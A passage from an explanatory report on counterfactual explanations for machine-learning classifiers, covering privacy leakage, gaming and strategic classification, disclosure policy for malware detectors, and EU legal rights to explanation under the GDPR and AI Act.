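Only C-CHVAE, which searches compressed records, made copying much harder. This protection may require counterfactuals that are farther from the original inputs. For the linear model on COMPAS, C-CHVAE's were almost four times as far away as those of Wachter and colleagues' method. On evenly spread inputs, agreement fell from 89 to 78 per cent when the number of queries doubled, apparently because the copying method assumes that counterfactuals lie near the boundary. A method without that assumption might do better, so the protection may also be temporary.

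### Whether someone's record was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a record was in a model's training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on diabetic patients, anyone whose record was in the data has diabetes.

Counterfactuals can help reveal whether a record was in the training data. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) explains that training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. A training record is therefore likely to be slightly farther from its nearest counterfactual than a similar record that wasn't used in training.

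In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested whether the distance between a record and its counterfactual reveals that the record was in the training data. They trained neural networks on 5,000 records each from Adult, HELOC and a dataset of diabetic hospital patients. One of their measures, AUC, is the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 on HELOC but never exceeded 0.51 on the other two datasets. The paper calls the leakage significant, which fits the HELOC results much better than the others.

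Pawelczyk and colleagues give more weight to how many training records an attack can identify while wrongly flagging very few other records, because an average can hide a small group of people whom the attack identifies with confidence. When it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other records, the best attack identified 5.1 per cent of the training records on HELOC, but at most 1.6 per cent on the other two datasets. Among 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, the HELOC attack would flag about 51 correctly and 10 wrongly. With 9,000 others, it would flag 90 wrongly, so most of the records it flagged would not be training records.

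Pawelczyk and colleagues got their best HELOC result with C-CHVAE, but they had to reverse the rule and treat a short distance as the sign of a training record. They suggest that C-CHVAE's autoencoder produces records that resemble its training data, which would put counterfactuals closer to training records. This is plausible, but an attacker would have to know in advance whether a short or a long distance indicates a training record.

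On simulated data, the attacks worked better as the number of features grew, into the thousands for linear models. Malware classifiers can have more than a thousand features, so the weak results on the Adult dataset may not apply to them.

### Collecting counterfactuals without querying the model

In the more recent *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker doesn't query the model and has only counterfactuals given to other people, plus a sample of records from the same population. Limiting each person's queries therefore can't prevent the attack. They applied attacks that other researchers developed for synthetic data, the artificial records that organisations share in place of real ones. The table gives the AUC of the combined attacks. ACS is a newer and larger version of Adult, and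 NICE copies values from a similar real record into the original input until its class changes.

| Source of counterfactuals | COMPAS | HELOC | Adult | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.694 | 0.495 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| DiCE | 0.602 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| NICE | 0.615 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| Real training records | 0.624 | 0.534 | 0.509 | 0.510 |

Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak more, and that attacks on the first two methods do little better than guessing. The COMPAS results contradict this, because the highest score there was for Wachter and colleagues' method, which never returned an exact training record.

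The design of the test may explain the high COMPAS scores. Babaei and colleagues removed any outside record identical to a training record. COMPAS has only eight features and about 6,000 people, many of whom share the same values, so this step would have removed mostly common records from the outside group. An attack could then do better than guessing by labelling common records as training data, without detecting anything the model had memorised.

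The low scores in the bottom row aren't fully reassuring either. The attack is barely better than guessing on Adult and ACS, even though every counterfactual in that row is somebody's training record. But the scores are averages over all the training records, so they are a poor measure of the risk to the few people whose records the lender hands out.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard defence against membership inference. A procedure that involves some randomness is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the method that generates the counterfactual has this property, an attacker's average accuracy on training records and other records is at most

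½ + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

This is about 55 per cent when ε is 0.1 and 82 per cent when ε is 1, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is small. It also covers only one counterfactual. If the search uses the training data again for each counterfactual, the total ε grows with the number of counterfactuals. A lender can avoid this by training the classifier with differential privacy and using a search that relies only on the classifier. FACE doesn't meet this condition because it returns training records.

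Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that training with differential privacy can make a classifier much less accurate. It could also move the decision boundary and leave applicants with larger changes to make. They did not measure either effect for counterfactuals. Differential privacy doesn't prevent someone from copying the model, since a linear classifier trained this way still has a straight boundary that one counterfactual can reveal.

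Babaei and colleagues tested an easier defence, adjusting the search, but found no setting that worked reliably. Changing DiCE's weights or restricting it to actionable features had inconsistent effects across datasets.

### When the counterfactual is a real person

Some methods return a real record as the counterfactual because it is certain to be realistic. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens point out in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (2022) that the recipient may be able to identify the person the record describes. Suppose a refused applicant receives the record of a 61-year-old dentist in her small town, including his income and debts. If he is the only dentist of that age in town, she can work out whose finances these are.

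The risk is greatest when a record is unique. In Babaei and colleagues' tests, real records returned as counterfactuals for ACS matched an average of 1.01 training records, so nearly all of them matched only one person's record. On COMPAS the average was 3.5. DiCE and the method from Wachter and colleagues almost never produced an exact match on any dataset. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals were also closer to the original inputs than the real records were, so avoiding real records doesn't necessarily make the changes larger. The drawback is that an invented record may describe someone who couldn't exist.

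Goethals and colleagues propose making counterfactuals k-anonymous, so that at least k people share the details that could identify them. A lender can do this by replacing exact values with broader ones, such as "aged 55 to 65" and "health professional".

Ranges can make a counterfactual less valid. Suppose the lender replaces (2, 1) with "a from 1.8 to 2.2 and b from 0.8 to 1.2". The classifier accepts only half of the inputs in that range, so an applicant could follow the advice and still be rejected. If the range for a were raised to between 2.1 and 2.5, the classifier would accept every input in it, but the applicant would have to make a larger change. Goethals and colleagues use a measure called pureness to judge how valid an anonymised counterfactual remains. They found that anonymising only the explanations gave better explanations than anonymising the whole dataset.

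Vo and colleagues tested a simpler version in which each record had to share its identifying details with at least one other. This usually protected sensitive details better, but it greatly reduced validity. It also did not stop one kind of re-identification, which still often succeeded on DiCE's counterfactuals.

Private retrieval protects the person who asks for a counterfactual. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) aims to let an applicant obtain the nearest accepted record without revealing her own details to the lender, and *What If, But Privately* (2025) takes up the same problem. But the applicant still receives someone else's record, unless the lender anonymises it first. A lender that can't see the queries also can't check whether they look like an attempt to copy its classifier.

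## Deciding who should receive a counterfactual when recipients may game the classifier

Someone who acts on a counterfactual may or may not change the outcome that the classifier is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change improvement if it alters the true label, such as whether a loan applicant would repay, and gaming if it alters only the classifier's prediction, as when a malware author disguises a file that still does harm.

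One example is a hospital that uses a classifier to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, which would hide a symptom without affecting the infection, whereas vaccination would lower the risk. A search for the nearest counterfactual will favour the cough drops if they are the smaller change.

People can game a classifier without lying or breaking a rule. For example, an applicant games a test when she pays for coaching that raises her score but not her ability.

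Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argues that people who adapt to an admissions rule and attackers who evade a detector face essentially the same mathematical problem. He adds that in detection only the makers of malicious inputs have a reason to change them, since the makers of harmless inputs want them to stay harmless. That overlooks false alarms, because the developer of a harmless program that a detector flags wants a different verdict as much as a malware author does.

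### Classifiers that expect a response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a designer who publishes a classifier and people who then decide whether to change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and refusal −1, so a person who would be refused makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The designer knows these costs and chooses the classifier whose decisions, after everyone has responded, will most often match the true labels people had before they changed anything.

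A refused person's best response is to switch to the accepted input that is easiest to reach, which is the nearest counterfactual if distance measures how hard the changes are to make. People who can see the whole classifier can work out this input themselves, and a counterfactual gives it to people who can't.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate gaming with the number of books in a child's home, which correlates with success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Suppose 200 children apply, one from a home with each number of books from 0 to 199. Suppose also that the children from homes with at least 100 books will do well, and that each book costs 0.05. A family will buy at most 39 books, since 40 would cost 2.

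If the school publishes a threshold of 100, the 39 unqualified families with 61 to 99 books buy enough books to be admitted. If it publishes a threshold of 139, families with at least 100 books can afford to reach it and the rest can't, so every decision is correct. But 39 qualified families have to buy a total of 780 books they won't read. The school will also refuse any qualified family that has fewer than 139 books and doesn't know the rule or doesn't want to game it. Keeping the raised threshold secret would therefore hurt the qualified families most.

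The school also has to estimate the cost of books correctly. A threshold of 139 admits 40 unqualified children if books cost half as much as the school thinks, and excludes 20 qualified children if they cost twice as much.

In a security setting, the designer can look for features that an attacker can't change without losing something. A spammer who removes a malware link from a message may get it past the filter, but the message no longer serves its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of how hard it is to change features were partly wrong.

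Their efficient algorithm requires each set of features to have a cost that doesn't depend on the person's original features. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding classifiers that are only locally optimal, meaning small adjustments can't improve them.

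The model counts every change as gaming because it keeps each person's original label. That assumption fits unread books and disguised malware, but not a loan applicant who pays off her debts.

### Choosing which counterfactuals to disclose

*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, the probability that someone repays depends only on her features, and this relationship stays the same after she changes them. A customer who reduces her credit card debt by 20 per cent becomes as likely to repay as other customers with that level of debt. The lender can then use counterfactuals to improve its pool of borrowers.

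The lender chooses a set of at most k counterfactuals and gives each refused applicant one of them. The applicant follows it if the cost of the change is no more than the benefit of the loan, which is set at 1. For each loan it grants, the lender gains the probability of repayment minus a break-even value.

Suppose the break-even value is 0.7 and a refused applicant has a repayment probability of 0.6. One counterfactual would raise this to 0.72 at a cost to her of 0.2, and another would raise it to 0.9 at a cost of 0.8. She would follow either, so the lender shows her the second, which increases its gain from 0.02 to 0.2 but reduces hers from 0.8 to 0.2. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that she will probably be better off in the long run. They may be right, but the lender makes the choice for her by hiding the first option.

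Finding the best set of counterfactuals is NP-hard, but a simple method guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible total gain for the lender: repeatedly add the counterfactual that increases the total most. Capping the size of the set also limits how much of the decision rule an outsider could reconstruct by posing as different applicants.

The lender can gain more by changing its decision rule at the same time. It may then refuse some applicants who are already above the break-even value, because a refusal gives them a reason to improve further. In the example, an applicant at 0.72 could lose a loan she would otherwise have received and have to make a change that mainly benefits the lender. The total gain doesn't measure whether this is fair.

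Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez simulated these choices with LendingClub loans and credit card records. Their methods earned the lender more than giving no explanations, giving the counterfactuals that required the smallest changes, or giving a diverse set. In the credit card data, most people who responded did not become more likely to repay when the lender optimised only the explanations, but many did when it also changed the decision rule. Without a requirement to cover every age group, the chosen counterfactuals did not cover people over 60.

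The lender kept its advantage even when applicants often saw a second counterfactual from the set. But the simulation picked that counterfactual at random, whereas people trying to game the lender would look for the most useful ones.

All of these gains depend on the changes making applicants more likely to repay. If the applicant at 0.6 games the classifier and her true probability stays at 0.6, the lender loses 0.1 on average instead of gaining 0.2. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that the relationship between features and repayment may change once people respond, and leave the problem to future work.

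### Recommending only real improvements

König and colleagues' method searches for the cheapest action that makes the desired true label likely enough. The quantity it has to keep above a chosen level is

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after action a | the person's features before it)

where Y is 1 if the true label is the desired one. The search considers only causes of Y, so it could recommend vaccination but never cough drops.

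The method needs causal knowledge to calculate γ. With a full structural causal model, it can estimate the effect on a particular person. If only a causal graph is available and there are no hidden common causes, it can estimate the average effect on similar people.

An improvement is of limited use to an applicant if the classifier doesn't recognise it. König and colleagues prove that, for a suitably accurate predictor with decision threshold t, an applicant whose recommended changes lead to improvement with probability γ will be accepted with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). If t is 0.5, this minimum is 90 per cent when γ is 0.95 and 50 per cent when γ is 0.75.

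They compared their method with ordinary counterfactuals and with the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues on four simulated datasets for which they knew the true causes. In one, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Both older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding contributions, and almost nobody who followed this advice became more skilled. König and colleagues' method recommended getting a degree or work experience. Its advice took more effort to follow, but it nearly always still worked after the classifier was retrained, while the older methods' advice often failed.

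The employer could instead make its classifier rely less on GitHub activity, but this could reduce the classifier's accuracy because that activity helps predict skill. If the employer keeps the classifier as it is and promises to accept everyone who follows the easier advice, it commits to hiring people who are still unqualified.

The method needs causal knowledge that is rarely available, as König and colleagues acknowledge. Their advice is also unsuitable for someone who wants to contest a decision. If the classifier turns a visitor away partly because of her country of origin, she needs a counterfactual that changes the country, even though she can't act on it.

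### When many people follow the same advice

Gaming can also destroy the pattern that the classifier relies on. Suppose that 100 job applicants have busy GitHub profiles and 80 of them are skilled. Then 100 unskilled applicants follow a counterfactual and make their profiles busy too. Now only 80 of the 200 are skilled, or 40 per cent. An employer that retrains its classifier on this data may start to reject all 200, including the 80 who were skilled from the start. If the counterfactual had instead led 75 of the newcomers to become skilled, 155 of the 200 would be skilled, or 78 per cent, and a busy profile would still be good evidence of skill.

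*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines this effect mathematically. It finds that improvement-focused advice can stay valid after many people follow it under a broad range of conditions, while counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse can't. The paper therefore advises decision makers to recommend only actions that can make the applicant better qualified. It also warns that decision makers could serve their own goals by steering applicants with recommendations, as the lender does in Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's model.

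"Improvement" can mean a higher predicted score even when the true label stays the same. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models actions that can affect both a person's features and the true outcome. In one version, people look for the least burdensome action that raises their predicted score by a required amount. The paper calls this requirement an improvement constraint, but an action could satisfy it without affecting the outcome.

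Even real improvement doesn't guarantee success when applicants compete for a fixed number of loans, as in Jabbari's model.

### What to tell people whom a security classifier flags

Most recipients of a counterfactual may be honest when the classifier judges loans, but most may be attackers when it detects malware. Suppose a malware detector flags 1,000 files in a week and 50 of them are harmless. Sending a counterfactual with every verdict would help 50 honest developers and up to 950 people who want to spread malware. The table compares four more cautious policies.

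| Policy | Benefit to someone wrongly flagged | Benefit to an attacker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counterfactuals for internal analysts only | An analyst may notice the mistake | None, unless the explanations leak | The person still has no grounds to contest the verdict |
| Causally relevant features only | A specific claim to dispute | A hint about which behaviour to conceal | The owner needs to know what causes harm |
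| Human review on appeal | A second judgement based on what the file does | A chance to deceive the reviewer | Staff time |
| No explanation | None | Only the verdict | Mistakes are hard to correct |

Disclosing a feature is safe only to the extent that changing it requires giving up the harm, as with the spammer's link. Naming only causally relevant features may not ensure this. The honest advice to a malware author is to remove the harmful behaviour, but a classifier doesn't observe harm directly. It may use certain program instructions as a sign that a file steals passwords, and an attacker who learns this may find a way to steal passwords without those instructions.

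Human review avoids much of this problem because the reviewer can examine the behaviour itself. If 40 of the 50 honest developers appeal, along with 60 attackers, and each review takes half an hour, the owner needs 50 hours of reviewing a week. Attackers whose files still do harm gain nothing from a competent review. The reviewer can use a counterfactual to see what the detector relied on without sending it to the person who appealed.

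The argument for secrecy is that any explanation makes evasion easier, and a single attacker can reuse what they learn or pass it on. Hardt and colleagues note that organisations often give gaming as a reason for keeping classifiers secret, especially in credit scoring. They reply that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Their reply is supported by the fact that attackers can copy a model using only its verdicts.

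However, a weak defence can still be useful. Withholding counterfactuals makes an attacker submit more queries, which takes time and may attract attention. Secrecy works better for a detector inside a company's network if outsiders can't see its verdicts. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

Secrecy makes it harder for people to contest a wrong flag. A developer whose program disappears from customers' computers needs to know why it was flagged before she can respond. A reasonable compromise is to give analysts full counterfactuals, and to give flagged people a short statement of the main facts and a right to human review. There is little reason to withhold a counterfactual when the recommended change would be a real improvement, such as removing a known flaw from a company's software.

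### What EU law requires

The owner of a classifier can't always choose to withhold an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

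The court held that this gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court added that the Austrian court could decide it's enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual could provide that information, but the judgment doesn't require one in every case.

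The right to an explanation mainly exists to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. They can also obtain human intervention in the cases the court quotes from the GDPR, including decisions needed for a contract. An appeal to a human reviewer therefore can't simply replace the explanation.

The agency had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. The judgment didn't address gaming, but a lender could use the same procedure if the details that would help people game its classifier are also trade secrets.

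These rights cover decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An automatic refusal of credit qualifies, and a bank's automatic freeze on someone's account might, but a blocked network connection usually wouldn't.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with the help of AI. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require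 a counterfactual.

The article's right to an explanation has three limits. It doesn't cover safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. Other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives the person no such right.

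The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on market surveillance and remedies, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, so an organisation could argue that the right begins only when the rules for those systems do, in December 2027. The GDPR's right to an explanation already applies.
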